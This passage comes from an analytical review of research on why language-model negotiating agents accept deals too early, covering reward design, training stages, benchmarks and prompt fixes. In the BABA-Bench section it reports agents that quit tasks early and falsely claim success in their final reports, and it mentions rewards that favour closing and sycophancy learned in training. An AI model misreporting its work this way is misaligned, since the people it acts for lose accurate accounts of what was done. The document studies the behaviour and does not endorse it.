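The training method makes the tie matter more. The model attempts the same negotiation eight times, and training then makes the attempts that scored above average more likely and those that scored below average less likely. If all eight attempts earn 1.50, as they would with the $30 customer, the model learns nothing from them. Imitation may have taught it to refuse such customers, but the reward does nothing to preserve that lesson, though a separate penalty for moving away from the imitation-trained model helps to. Meanwhile,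 every profitable sale to a $100 customer earns more than walking away, so the model becomes more likely to accept, and this tendency can extend to customers it should refuse.

The smaller model's results as a seller fit this account. Before any training, it made a deal in 4% of negotiations where no profitable deal was possible. Imitation lowered this rate to 0.5% against GPT-4.1 and 0.25% against o3-mini, which wasn't an opponent in training. Reinforcement learning then raised the rates to 4% and 6.5%, respectively. The larger model stayed at or below 0.25% throughout, so the flaw in the reward doesn't affect every model equally.

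The tie explains bad deals better than early ones, though. When a bargaining zone exists, the reward ranks accepting and refusing correctly. Suppose the workshop's agent accepts $55 in three of the eight attempts. In the other five it refuses, then sells at $70 four times and loses the customer once. Accepting $55 has a utility of 0.25, below the average of 0.34 for the eight attempts, so training makes it less frequent.

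The result changes if the agent bargains badly. Suppose its five refusals lead to only two sales at $70 and three lost customers. The average utility is now 0.22, so the training makes accepting $55 more frequent. That is correct at the agent's current skill, because refusing earns it an average of only 0.20. But an agent that stops refusing also stops practising the later rounds, and may never learn to play them well enough for refusing to be the better choice. This is how an outcome reward could produce a lasting habit of accepting early without rewarding any deal above its worth. Blocking the agent's acceptances wouldn't reveal the loss, because the agent would do badly if it played on.

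The two consistency checks and a limit on text length may also have favoured short negotiations. An agent that accepts the first offer it gets can't fail either check, while one that refuses $55 and later settles for $52 loses 0.25 points. In the lamp example that is worth $15, as much as the whole profit from selling at $55. A ten-round negotiation could approach the length limit, and negotiations that exceeded it scored zero. The researchers arranged for the model to learn almost nothing directly from those negotiations, so they couldn't teach it that holding out could get a better price. If their zeros counted towards the average of the eight attempts, shorter negotiations would also have looked better by comparison.

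### Did reinforcement learning make the models settle early?

Bergemann and colleagues write that imitation taught the models to hold out for good terms and reinforcement learning taught them to close the deal. Surplus shares roughly doubled after imitation and fell back after reinforcement learning, while deal rates mostly fell and then rose. On most measures, the fully trained models ended within 2 percentage points of where they had started.

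Multiplying the two figures gives the average share of the surplus over all feasible deals. The table shows the result for the larger model as a seller and the smaller one as a buyer. Where the paper's text doesn't give an exact figure, the table uses the highest value consistent with it.

| Model, role and opponent | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
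| 14B seller, GPT-4.1 | 97.3% × 39.4% = 38% | 49.3% × at most 68% = at most 34% | 99.0% × 40.2% = 40% |
| 14B seller, o3-mini | 94.5% × 33.2% = 31% | 41.0% × at most 68% = at most 28% | 95.5% × 37.8% = 36% |
| 8B buyer, GPT-4.1 | 53.5% × 22.4% = 12% | 69.8% × 40.8% = 28% | at most 100% × 20.4% = at most 20% |
| 8B buyer, o3-mini | 57.0% × 11.2% = 6% | 69.5% × 36.1% = 25% | at most 100% × 11.6% = at most 12% |

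As a seller, the larger model got good prices after imitation but lost more than half of its feasible deals, which left it worse off than before any training. Reinforcement learning led it to accept worse prices and recover the deals, and it ended up earning more than at either earlier stage. Its refusals had been costing it money, so the change isn't evidence that the reward taught it to settle early.

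The flawed reward can't easily explain the smaller model's results as a buyer. Imitation had more than doubled what it earned, and reinforcement learning took away much of that gain. Even if the model had closed every feasible deal after reinforcement learning, it would have earned less than it did after imitation. Utility, one part of the reward, is the surplus share, so the training moved the model towards behaviour that scored lower on that part. The model may have gained on the other parts, for example by making fewer errors in its commands, or the training may have worked badly.

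The smaller model's loss is compatible with a bias towards closing, but the experiment doesn't show whether the model accepted too soon or raised its offers too fast. It was also a pilot study with one training opponent and two sizes of model. If a reward for closing causes early settlement, blocking the model's acceptances should raise its earnings more after reinforcement learning than before.

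### When failed talks earn nothing

In *Learning to Negotiate*, Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026) also gave failed talks a reward of zero. They gave two copies of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model opposing aims, such as keeping costs down and getting the best quality, and had them discuss a dilemma for up to seven rounds. GPT-4o-mini judged whether the copies had agreed on a plan and scored the plan from 0 to 5. During training, the agreement rate rose from about 92% to 97%, and the average number of rounds to agree fell from about 2.3 to 1.9.

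The reward gave no bonus for speed, but the two copies scored nothing if they failed to agree. If they have a plan worth 4 points and could improve it to 5 by talking further, continuing is worthwhile only if the risk of ending without agreement is below 20%. A model that overestimates this risk will stop too soon.

This training aimed for consensus, though, rather than profit. The score depended on the joint plan, so neither copy could earn more by holding out for its own side, and conceding quickly carried no penalty. The faster agreements weren't obviously worse. GPT-5.2 rated the trained model's way of resolving the conflict above the original's in 57–63% of the pairs it judged consistently. Anantaprayoon and colleagues warn, however, that faster agreement may mean "premature compromise", which their measures might not detect.

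Another of their results suggests that the zero reward wasn't the main reason the model agreed faster. They trained a separate copy on open-ended questions, with no negotiation and so no failed talks to penalise. In later negotiations, this copy also needed fewer rounds to agree than the original.

| Version of the model | Rounds, always choosing the likeliest word | Rounds, with some randomness |
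|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.13 | 2.07 |
| Trained on open-ended questions | 1.73 | 1.67 |
| Trained on negotiations | 1.60 | 1.64 |

Training without negotiation produced a fall at least three-quarters as large as training with it. The copy trained on open-ended questions was rewarded for expressing Collective Agency, a broad ideal that includes benevolence and supporting other people's ability to act. It learned to give high-minded answers, and afterwards it agreed sooner and on worse terms. It also resolved conflicts less well, and GPT-5.2 chose its solutions over the original's only 40–42% of the time.

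This comparison of two training runs is some of the better evidence that training a model to give answers that win approval can shorten negotiations, even though the model did the scoring itself, without human raters. The runs also differed in several other ways, including the penalty for drifting from the original model, so the comparison doesn't isolate a cause.

### Learning to call a task finished

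An agent may also settle early because it has learned to end tasks of any kind. In much agent training, a model works on a task and then issues a command to submit the result. If attempts that run out of time score zero and submitted work sometimes scores well, training makes the model submit more often. In a negotiation, accepting an offer is the command that ends the task with a deal, so the habit could carry over.

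*BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) provides evidence that agents often stop too soon. The benchmark has 47 simulated cases in which an agent helps a patient get care. In one, the agent has to find out which insurance plan will pay for a patient's new walker, get a prescription and place the order. Agents can take up to 150 actions and can end the case at any time with a "finish" command. Vasudevan and colleagues ran 14 recent models three times on each case.

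The agents failed to achieve everything required in 1,053 of the 1,974 runs. In 744 of those failures (71%), the agent itself ended the case with work still to do. Only 219 reached the action limit. In 97% of the early finishes, the agent had performed at least one operation, such as placing an order.

An agent can stop early without believing the work is complete. Reviewers who couldn't see the results read the agents' final reports and found 233 that clearly claimed success after an incomplete run. So in roughly two-thirds or more of the early finishes, the agent didn't clearly claim to have finished. Some of these agents may have given up or run out of ideas.

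Vasudevan and colleagues think the main problem was that agents couldn't work out what to do next. When they gave two models a verified series of steps, the share of runs that passed every check rose from 29.8% to 91.5% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and from 44.0% to 97.2% for Muse Spark 1.2. A strong urge to finish should have cut many of those runs short as well. But with a list of steps, an agent can also see when it has finished, so the result doesn't rule out a weaker tendency to stop when the remaining work is unclear. A negotiator usually faces this uncertainty because it can't see how much more the other side would pay.

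Other differences also make the comparison with bargaining only suggestive. An agent that stops before ordering the walker has failed at its task, whereas the workshop's agent makes a real sale when it accepts $55 and may have followed its instructions exactly. Ending a patient's case with work undone is arguably closer to quitting a negotiation without a deal, which would be a different problem from settling early. The benchmark also had no opponent who gained when the agent stopped.

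Vasudevan and colleagues cite earlier research on false success, in which an agent reports that it has done something it hasn't. False success accounted for 45–48% of failures in tests where only the agent could act, but 3% in a test where a simulated user could also act. If this difference holds generally, a habit of declaring tasks finished might be weaker in a negotiation, where the other side also acts.

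Researchers could test this idea with existing models. In BABA-Bench, all of Gemini 3.7 Flash's failed runs ended before the action limit, while Inkling used all 150 actions in 54% of its runs. If a general habit of finishing causes early settlement, models that stop early, like Gemini 3.7 Flash, should also lose more in bargaining by accepting too soon. Comparing only two models would be weak evidence, because they also differ in skill. A correlation across a dozen or more models, after controlling for skill, would be fairly good evidence.

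### The same model at each stage of training

A more decisive test would compare checkpoints of one model, which are versions saved at different stages of training, in the same bargaining game. The test needs at least four: the base model, a copy trained by imitation, and two copies of the imitation-trained model, one then given preference training and the other trained on outcomes. If the same copy went through both in turn, the second stage could hide or exaggerate the effect of the first.

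| Proposed cause | Where early settlement should increase | What else should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Raters who like agreement | After preference training | The agent accepts less when the other side sounds disappointed |
| Transcripts that end in a deal | After imitation | Adding sensible walk-aways to the transcripts reduces it |
| Rewards that favour closing | After training on bargaining outcomes | Changing the reward changes the acceptance threshold |
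| A habit of finishing tasks | After training on outcomes of other tasks | The agent also stops early when it works alone |

The last row needs a fifth checkpoint, trained on tasks such as programming and never on bargaining. Without it, we couldn't tell whether a model settles early out of a habit of finishing tasks or because it was rewarded for closing deals.

The tester would have to run the blocking test on every checkpoint, with the same counterpart throughout, rather than just compare how soon each one accepts. A checkpoint that bargains badly has a low continuation value and may be right to take $55, while a more skilled one should refuse it. The raw base model is harder to test because it continues text and doesn't reliably follow instructions. One solution is to give every checkpoint the same unfinished transcript, ending with the offer of $55, and compare the probabilities each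 assigns to accepting and refusing. This also keeps differences in earlier concessions from affecting the result.

Chatterjee, Miller and Parepally (2024) came close to making part of this comparison in *AgreeMate*, an early project for a course at the University of Maryland. They trained a small Llama model on DealOrNoDeal to produce a buyer, a seller and a version that could play both roles. They report how well the training converged but don't compare the trained models' deals with the original model's. That comparison would have shown what imitating a corpus of mostly successful talks does to a language model.

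The paper reports that larger Llama models agreed more often and in fewer turns than smaller ones. But the instructions told every agent to accept reasonable offers close to its target, so the larger models may simply have followed instructions better. The agreement rates are also rough. In one published conversation, both sides had named $8 when the 15 turns ran out, but the researchers recorded it as a rejection.

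The experiment by Bergemann and colleagues covers more of the test. Three checkpoints of each model played the same 800 negotiations in each role against each of two opponents, 19,200 in total. But the experiment had no stage of preference training that could be examined separately, and the models the researchers call "base" weren't raw text predictors. Anantaprayoon and colleagues started from what appears to be the same 14-billion-parameter release and describe it as an instruction-following model, which means it had already been through post-training.

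The smaller model was already giving away most of the surplus before any training in bargaining. When it bought the cheapest goods from o3-mini, it kept only 1.8%, compared with 31.5% after imitation. A reward for closing deals in this game may have brought the weakness back, but it can't have been the original source.

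## Other explanations, and games where models do not settle early

An agent can accept $55 for the lamp too soon without placing any value on closing a deal. Its instructions may push it to take any profitable offer, or it may be cautious because failed talks pay nothing. It may not know that the customer would pay more, or it may be unable to plan over several turns. Each explanation makes a prediction that completion bias doesn't. In some games, language models bargain for longer than they should, and a general account of early settlement has to fit those games too.

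### What else could make an agent accept $55

Prompts for negotiating agents often include the statement that any deal above the agent's limit is better than no deal, which ignores the value of continuing to bargain. An agent that applied this statement literally would sell the lamp for $41 in round 2. A tester can check whether the statement causes early acceptance by deleting it and changing nothing else. If completion bias is the cause, the agent will still accept too soon.

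Caution is harder to rule out. Refusing $55 means giving up a certain $15 for an 80% chance of $30. An agent that cares only about average profit should refuse whenever the chance is above 50%. A cautious agent values each extra dollar less than the one before. If it values a profit at its square root, for example, it should refuse only when the chance is above 71%. That agent would still refuse $55 here, so only stronger caution could explain the mistake. A tester can offer the same choice, $15 for certain or an 80% chance of $30, as a plain bet with no customer. If the agent takes the bet but still accepts $55 from the customer when it knows the odds, caution can't be the whole explanation.

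If an agent settles early because it doesn't know what the counterpart would pay, telling it should raise its earnings, as it did for two of the TERMS-Bench agents.

An agent that can't plan should choose well when it has only one counter-offer left, and worse as the number of remaining rounds grows. How much this lowers its payoff depends on the game. In the game of five random offers, a seller that looks only one round ahead holds out for $50 every time and earns just 5% less than the best policy. Poor planning should lower the payoff more in games with several issues, because an agent may have to give something up now to get something better later.

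### Knowing what the other side wants without profiting from it

Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, tested a game of this kind. One copy of Qwen3-235B negotiated the sale of a car to another. They had to agree on ten terms, including the price, car model and warranty, and each agent had its own private weights for the terms. In some games, one or both agents also received a list of the other's priorities, sorted into critical, important and flexible. The researchers ran 100 negotiations for each arrangement. Payoffs were scaled from 0, the worst contract an agent could accept, to 1, its ideal contract.

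| Who knew the other side's priorities | Buyer's payoff in deals | Seller's payoff in deals | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Telling the seller what the buyer wanted helped the buyer. The buyer's gain of 0.069 is more than three standard errors, while the seller's loss of 0.044 is less than two and could be chance. When the researchers repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1, the buyer gained 0.070 and the seller lost only 0.016, so it is safer to conclude only that the seller did not benefit. The buyer's gain disappears if failed talks count as zero, because more talks failed when the seller was informed. But that failure rate is unreliable, since the same setup with neither side informed failed 13% of the time in this experiment and 5% in another.

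The agents did register what the other side wanted. A second language model read their private reasoning, and the accuracy of informed buyers' statements about the seller passed roughly 0.7 by the middle of the negotiation. These buyers already had a list of the seller's preferences, so this mostly shows that they used it. Uninformed agents also did better than chance, which is stronger evidence that the model can infer preferences from a conversation.

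When the two sides wanted different options for the model, interior, warranty or service, the buyer got its choice in 63–91% of cases. The clearest evidence of poor bargaining is that sellers who gave up their preferred model or interior got almost the same price as sellers who kept it, with an average difference of less than $1,000.

Cosentino and colleagues also measured this turn by turn. For the K terms that matter most to an agent, its own gain from a new offer is

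g = (1/K) · Σ sign(θₖ) · Δₖ

where θₖ is the agent's weight on term k and Δₖ is the change in that term since its last offer. When an agent moved its offer towards what it believed the other side wanted, its own gain was usually near zero or negative. The researchers take this as a failure to trade concessions, but ordinary haggling would also score badly. Suppose the customer's agent rises from $45 to $55 and the workshop's agent responds by dropping from $90 to $80. The workshop's own gain is negative, although the customer has just made an equal concession.

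In 123 negotiations over a sedan, the final price followed the first price proposed much more closely than it followed the weight either side placed on price. The permitted price ranges were the same in all of these games, so differences in range can't have inflated this result as they did the correlations of Ríos and colleagues. But this paper, like theirs, doesn't report how many turns the deals took, so it can't show whether agents accepted quickly.

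A template that made agents ask for something in return did not clearly help, which suggests they needed more than a reminder. In a second experiment, the researchers required each agent to name a term to concede, a term to demand and a package combining them before every offer. Among informed agents, the distance from the nearest Pareto-optimal contract hardly changed (0.053 without the template, 0.058 with it), and failed talks rose from 13% to 20%, which could be chance. DeepSeek-R1 didn't clearly improve either. In one exchange, each proposal made sense on its own, but the pair made no progress. The buyer offered a larger down payment for a $7,000 trade-in allowance, and the seller replied by adding accessories and cutting the allowance back to $5,000.

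This favours poor planning over ignorance as the explanation. It also suggests why information helped in TERMS-Bench but not here. An agent that knows the counterpart's limit knows what price to ask for, whereas an agent that knows its priorities still has to plan a series of trades around them. But the researchers inferred poor planning by ruling out other explanations, and didn't test an aid that plans over several turns.

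The prompts are a further complication. They told every agent that making a deal was important and that it should seriously consider accepting reasonable offers. They also said that any deal above its reservation value was better than none. The reservation value was the value of the worst contract in the agent's permitted range, so nearly every contract it could sign was above it. The instructions then changed on a schedule:

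| Turn | Instruction |
|---|---|
| 2–5 | Discuss preferences |
| 6 onwards, no complete offer yet | Propose a complete deal |
| 6–15, offer on the table | Push for better terms, or accept if the offer is good enough |
| 16–30, offer on the table | Converge towards a deal |
| 31 onwards, offer on the table | Accept anything above the reservation value, or make one last counter-offer |

All the agents received these instructions, so the instructions can't explain the differences between informed and uninformed agents. They could explain why sellers gave so much away. Any measure of when these agents settled would also partly reflect the schedule.

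### Slow agreement when waiting is expensive

In the supply-chain game that Liang and Xu studied, the models took an average of 2.98 rounds, more than twice the 1.25 for equilibrium players, even though failed talks paid nothing and every round of delay cost money. That average covers the 2,160 games, out of 9,840, in which a model bargained with a copy of itself. The other games varied the pairings, prompts and payoffs.

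Liang and Xu trace the delay partly to sellers' opening offers. In equilibrium, a seller designs its first offer so that only a buyer with high demand accepts. The models instead opened at about 60 units, halfway between the quantities that suit the two types of buyer. Sellers' opening offers can't be the main cause, because games in which the buyer opened lasted about as long (2.97 rounds, against 2.99).

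The models responded to the cost of waiting. They took 3.39 rounds on average when both sides were patient and 2.63 when the buyer was very impatient. When the researchers removed the cost, games between patient sides lengthened to 4.02 rounds. More reasoning effort shortened GPT-5.2's negotiations without changing how the two sides divided the surplus, so the model had probably been wasting rounds at lower effort.

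In one comparison, longer talks went with higher seller profits. When GPT-5.2 sold to the weaker GPT-5-mini, the talks lasted 2.46 rounds and the seller earned $931. When the models swapped roles, the talks lasted 2.03 rounds and the seller earned $680. The swap also changed the skill of both the seller and the buyer, so the extra rounds may not have caused the extra profit.

Although the models were slow on average, they may still have settled some negotiations too early. Excluding losses from delay, nearly two-thirds of the surplus they lost came from profitable deals with poor terms, which further bargaining might have improved.

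Liang and Xu also argue against a single explanation based on training with human feedback. A common effect of training should favour the same side in every model, but buyers kept 91% of the surplus when Alibaba's strongest model played itself and 38% when OpenAI's did. This is a reasonable argument about who gets the surplus, but it has little bearing on when models settle, because a model could favour either side and still settle at once.

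### Refusing offers until time runs out

In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Temporal Awareness Failures in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) found a much stronger case of holding out. Their main model was GPT-5.1-chat-latest, the version used in ChatGPT at the time. One copy played an employer and another a job candidate, and they negotiated seven terms, including salary and starting date. They had four, five or six minutes, and the simulator deducted time for each message as if it were spoken at 150 words a minute.

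When the agents learned the time limit only at the start, they closed 4% of 300 negotiations. When each message also showed the time remaining, they closed 32%. In separate games with a limit of five to nine messages instead of a clock, they closed 98–100%.

With a message limit, these agents could nearly always agree within five messages. Under a time limit without updates, they exchanged 6.7 messages on average and almost never agreed, even though the final offers were worth about 19,500 points to the pair and their outside options only 9,000 combined. An agent that valued finishing immediately would have accepted an earlier offer, so this is good evidence that GPT-5.1-chat-latest has no strong, general completion bias.

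The 4% figure depends heavily on the simulated speech. An average message of 93 words took 37 seconds, so a four-minute limit left room for about six messages. When Sehgal and colleagues removed the speech delay, the agents closed every deal at limits of two minutes or more, with or without updates. But at 30 seconds, they closed 1% of deals without updates and 84% with them. The agents settle eventually, but they don't speed up without reminders of the deadline.

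Message length also distorts the comparison between models. Without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 closed no deals. The researchers suggest this may reflect weak bargaining skill, but its messages averaged about 200 words, or 80 seconds of speech, so it could send only about three in four minutes. GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason before it replies, closed the most deals, at 45% without updates and 72% with them.

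In another version, every message included a reminder that the deadline was approaching and that the agent should act with urgency, but didn't state how much time was left. The agents closed even more deals than with the countdown. The reminder appeared from the first turn, when the deadline was still minutes away, so wording alone can make a model readier to accept. Here that led to deals that would otherwise have failed, but in a game with rounds to spare, the same reminder could cause early settlement.

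### More information and harder demands

Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, tested ten models, including several released in 2026, in three kinds of market. They varied how much each agent knew about the others' values and costs, and kept the other instructions the same.

The losses were largest in an auction with three buyers and three sellers. Each agent submits one sealed price. The auction pairs the highest bid with the lowest asking price, and those two agents trade at the midpoint if the bid is at least as high as the asking price. When agents knew everyone's exact values and costs instead of only their rankings, total gains fell for nine of the ten models. Groups of Grok 4.7 agents dropped from 97.4% of the maximum to 62.1%, and groups of Claude Opus 5.5 agents dropped from 94.6% to 64.1%.

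In the lamp example, suppose both sides know that the workshop's cost is $40 and the customer's limit is $100. The workshop might still ask for $75 and the customer might bid $65. Both would gain from a sale at $70, but the prices don't meet, so they lose the $60 they could have shared. These agents were demanding too much. But an auction with a single round of sealed prices has no offers to accept, so it can't show when a model would settle.

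The bargaining game is more informative about timing. A buyer and a seller exchange up to two, four or six messages about one price, and the last message can only accept or reject. Erdogan and colleagues score each deal by

4(v − p)(p − c) / (v − c)²

where v is the buyer's value, c the seller's cost and p the price. An equal split scores 1, and the lamp at $55 scores 0.75. With four messages, full information raised GPT-5.1's agreement rate from 70% to 93%, compared with games in which the agents knew only that a profitable price existed. The average score of its deals fell from 0.84 to 0.24, which is the score of a deal that leaves one side with about 6% of the surplus.

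A responder that accepts so little may still be right to do so. In this game the opener always makes the last offer, waiting costs nothing, and both sides get nothing if the responder refuses that last offer. If both know each other's limits, a rational opener can hold out for almost everything. Grok 4.7 came close as a seller, keeping 98.7% of the surplus when it opened a six-message game. Players in Rubinstein's bargaining model split the money more evenly because delay costs both of them and neither has a last offer.

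Most of the other models didn't bargain this way, and their responders did far better in longer games. With full information, GPT-6 Sol's deals scored 0.06 when the responder could only accept or reject, and 0.83 in six-message games. This suggests that being able to make counter-offers helps responders a lot against such openers, and that responders who accept the first price would do worse.

Full information also led GPT-5.1 to bargain for longer. In six-message games against itself, it made the last possible offer in 17 of 30 negotiations, compared with 5 of 30 when the agents knew only that a profitable price existed. In 13 of those 17, it raised its demand at the end, when the other side could no longer make a counter-offer.

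Full information lowered the group's total gains for some models and raised them for others. In a game of trading two resources, it reduced GPT-6 Sol's total gains from 97.7% to 90.8% of the maximum but raised Claude Sonnet 5's from 72.1% to 85.6%. With ten resources, where good trades are harder to find, it raised total gains for nine of the ten models.

One finding looks like a bias towards accepting offers. In 13 of 180 bargaining games without full information, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept a price that would have lost it money, and the software blocked the deal. In 11 of the 13, the model wrote in its explanation that it should reject the offer. But the required format put the decision before the explanation, so the model may have decided before doing the arithmetic. If it mistakenly rejected profitable offers just as often, the errors would be due to carelessness rather than a bias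 towards closing.

The instructions in this study discouraged early settlement, whereas those that Cosentino and colleagues used encouraged it. The trading prompt told agents not to stop at the first mutually beneficial offer or accept an offer merely because it was profitable. The bargaining prompt said that agreement earned no extra reward. Agents that hold out under these prompts may simply be following instructions.

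*Explicit Cooperation Shapes Human-Like Multi-Agent LLM Negotiation* tested the effect of instructions more directly. In role-plays where each side had an outside option, models succeeded 50–80% less often when they were not explicitly told to cooperate. Without those instructions, they also succeeded 50–60% less often than people in earlier studies, although those people may have faced different conditions. Giving the agents an agreeable personality made only a marginal difference. This is some evidence against agreeableness as a general cause of early settlement, but a personality described in a prompt may be a poor substitute for sycophancy learned in training.

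### Which features go with settling early

Models settle sooner when they can see that a limit is near, when delay reduces their payoff or when their instructions favour agreement. The evidence that information and model generation affect how early they settle is weaker.

| Feature | Settling sooner or more often | Holding out | Quality of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | Countdown, message limit or reminder to hurry | Time limit stated only at the start | Same model and task, but simulated speech used up much of the time |
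| Cost of delay | Very impatient buyer | No charge for delay | Same models and game, though the prompt changed with the cost |
| Instructions | Told to cooperate | Not told to cooperate | Direct for the instruction, weak for the comparison with people |
| Information | Exact limits hidden | Exact limits known | Same game, but the timing evidence covers only GPT-5.1 |
| Model generation | Older or weaker models | Newer or stronger models | Skill, message length, reasoning time and prompts also differ |

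The payoff from no deal does not seem to have much effect on whether models agree. They agreed nearly every time both in the supply-chain game, where no deal was worth nothing, and in the hiring game with a message limit, where each side had an outside option worth 4,500 points. The outside option therefore can't explain why the same agents failed to agree under a time limit. Neither study varied only this payoff, so it could still have a smaller effect.

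Instructions are the most serious confound in comparisons between studies. The car buyers and sellers were told to converge, while the resource traders were told to keep looking for something better. The two studies also used different models and games, so nobody can tell how much of the difference in behaviour comes from newer models. Running both sets of instructions on the same models in the same game would isolate the effect of the instructions.

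## Changing the behaviour with instructions and acceptance rules

Anyone who deploys a negotiating agent can try to correct early settlement without retraining the model. The options range from a better prompt, which the agent may not follow, to code that blocks an acceptance even if the agent tries to accept. The stricter options control the agent more reliably, but they do more damage if the person who sets them misjudges the other side.

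### Better instructions

For the workshop's agent, better instructions would state the $40 reservation value, give a target such as $75, and require at least one counter-offer before the agent accepts anything below the target. The scaffold would also include the number of remaining rounds in each message. Without a target, the agent can compare an offer only with its reservation value, and $55 looks good next to $40. The round count lets the agent see that it can still ask for more, although near the end it may lead the agent to rush into a poor deal.

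The compulsory counter-offer carries almost no risk if the customer's $55 offer stays open while the agent asks for $70, but it can lose the sale if refusing ends the talks. A regular customer may also notice that the agent always refuses the first offer, and start by offering $50 instead.

Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues, in *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, tested prompts that gave progressively more strategic guidance. Their agents divided a set of items that each side valued differently. The researchers estimated what each agent earned against the others and looked for equilibria in a meta-game, where a player's only choice is which agent to send. The agents included nine language-model variants, simple rule-based players and players trained by reinforcement learning.

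Smithline and colleagues found that agents given more guidance made fewer blatant mistakes. But accepting $55 for a lamp that cost $40 isn't a blatant mistake, so the result doesn't show that guidance makes agents accept later. The researchers also found that a rigid strategy called Tough exposed weaknesses in Gemini and Claude models, so developers should test a new prompt against a stubborn opponent as well as a cooperative one.

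Telling an agent to bargain hard may do little, since buyers in Project Deal who asked for this paid no less than those who didn't. Precise instructions carry a risk, because an agent that knows its limit can reveal it to the other side, as sellers run by GPT-4.1-mini often did in the house sale.

### More time to think

An agent that settles early because it misjudges its prospects might do better if it reasons before each move. In *The Price of Thought*, Hakimov, Bernard and colleagues tested this by switching models' reasoning on and off in three games, played in English, German and Italian. The first game uses the item-division task from DealOrNoDeal. In the second, two players rearrange objects on separate grids until the grids match. In the third, they agree on what to keep aboard a sinking balloon. Each model played against itself and received a score out of 100, based on how often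 it finished a game within the rules and how good the result was.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 61.1 | 92.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 61.4 | 90.5 |
| Claude 4 | 62.6 | 86.6 |
| Qwen-3 | 19.0 | 75.0 |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 10.8 | 15.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 35.7 | 15.1 |

The Llama row compares two separately trained models, which may explain why its score fell. Reasoning made GPT-5 cost almost four times as much to run, but that would rarely matter in a negotiation over a lamp. If the negotiation cost 2 cents without reasoning and 8 cents with it, the extra 6 cents would be far less than the $9 the workshop's agent loses by accepting $55.

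These scores mostly measure how well the two players did together. The players in the grid game have no conflict of interest. In half of the item-division games, the players had to maximise their combined score. In the other half, the researchers measured only how close the deal was to Pareto optimal, so a player that gave away nearly everything could still score well. Reasoning therefore seems to help models find good joint deals and follow the rules, but these games don't show whether it helps one side hold out for more. Liang and Xu's results suggest it may not, since extra reasoning shortened GPT-5.2's negotiations without changing how the two sides split the surplus.

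### Giving the agent a score

A prompt can also tell the agent how to score a possible deal. Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2026), in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, did this for buyers. Their benchmark, AgoraBench, has nine kinds of market, including monopolies, markets where either side may deceive the other, and markets where the buyer can pay in instalments. The score is

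MERIT = 1.01 × (w − p)/(w − c) + 0.88 × (a − p)/(a − c) + 1.10 × m

where p is the agreed price, w the most the buyer would pay, c the seller's cost and a the seller's opening price. The first fraction is the buyer's surplus share, and the second measures how far the buyer brought the price down. The last term, m, measures how closely the product matches what the buyer wanted, with 1 for an exact match. The researchers chose the weights to fit the judgements of 180 people who compared pairs of negotiations.

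With this score in the prompt, buyers began to estimate the seller's cost. One reasoned that the cost was probably near $400, so a price of $450 would give the buyer half the surplus. An ordinary prompt to reason before acting produced vaguer plans, such as feigning disinterest.

Six buyer models negotiating with a DeepSeek-v3.2 seller over one product scored an average of 1.58 out of 3 with the ordinary prompt and 1.75 with the MERIT prompt. About 96% of negotiations ended in a deal with either prompt, so the improvement came almost entirely from better prices. If the workshop had opened at $120, the improvement would have saved the customer about $6 on the lamp.

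Oh and colleagues say that buyers with the ordinary prompt settled too quickly because they made premature assumptions. The better prices under the MERIT prompt fit that explanation, but the prompt could also have improved the buyers' offers, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. The researchers also judged the MERIT buyers by the score they were told to pursue, which favours them, but these buyers did better on raw prices and profits too.

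The score is flawed when there is only one product, because any purchase then matches what the buyer wanted and earns 1.10 points whatever the price. In the lamp example, those points are worth as much to the customer's agent as a price cut of about $40. They are a bonus for closing, since the surplus share already counts the benefit of getting the lamp. An agent that fully pursued this score would therefore have a completion bias. A developer who borrows the method should score only the surplus and give zero for no deal.

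### A scaffold that tracks and plans

A more elaborate scaffold can make the agent keep notes on what the other side wants and plan each round before writing a message. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested such a scaffold on 13 models in cases from an MBA negotiation course, with a limit of six rounds.

The scaffold helped weaker models much more than the strongest ones. In a job-offer negotiation with several issues, where each model played against itself, the scaffold raised Claude Opus 4.5's average joint surplus from 0.800 to 0.903 of the maximum, Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 0.754 to 0.860, and GPT-5's only from 0.960 to 0.970. Pairs of MBA students averaged 0.874. Several models did significantly worse than the students without the scaffold, but none did with it. The template that made agents name a concession and a demand before each offer had no clear benefit for the car buyers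 and sellers, perhaps because it didn't help them plan ahead.

GPT-5 also negotiated against the students. In a property sale where only the price was negotiable, it took 60.3% of the surplus on average over 68 completed deals. It did significantly better than the students with or without the scaffold, and the scaffold's effect was too small to distinguish from chance. GPT-5 was always the buyer, so its role may explain part of its lead. In a job offer negotiation with seven issues, where GPT-5 had the scaffold, students who had just been coached on such cases kept 53.8% over 40 deals, which wasn't significantly different from an even split.

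These results suggest that a strong model can negotiate about as well as trained people, at least when the talks end in a deal. They don't show whether the model accepted at the right time.

The extra planning hurt some weaker models. In negotiations with several issues, Claude Sonnet 4.5's calculation accuracy fell from 80.0% to 56.8% with the scaffold, possibly because it had more text to keep track of. An agent that miscalculates a package's value can't reliably tell whether it meets a threshold, so the scaffold should do that arithmetic in code.

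### Asking the principal

An agent can also consult its principal, the person it acts for, before it accepts a deal. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, measured the effect of such consultation in 11,200 runs of seven games with eight models. The principal, played by the language model GPT-5.6 Terra, could advise its agent before the talks, answer questions during them, and approve or refuse the final deal. The other side's agent was the same model but had no principal to consult.

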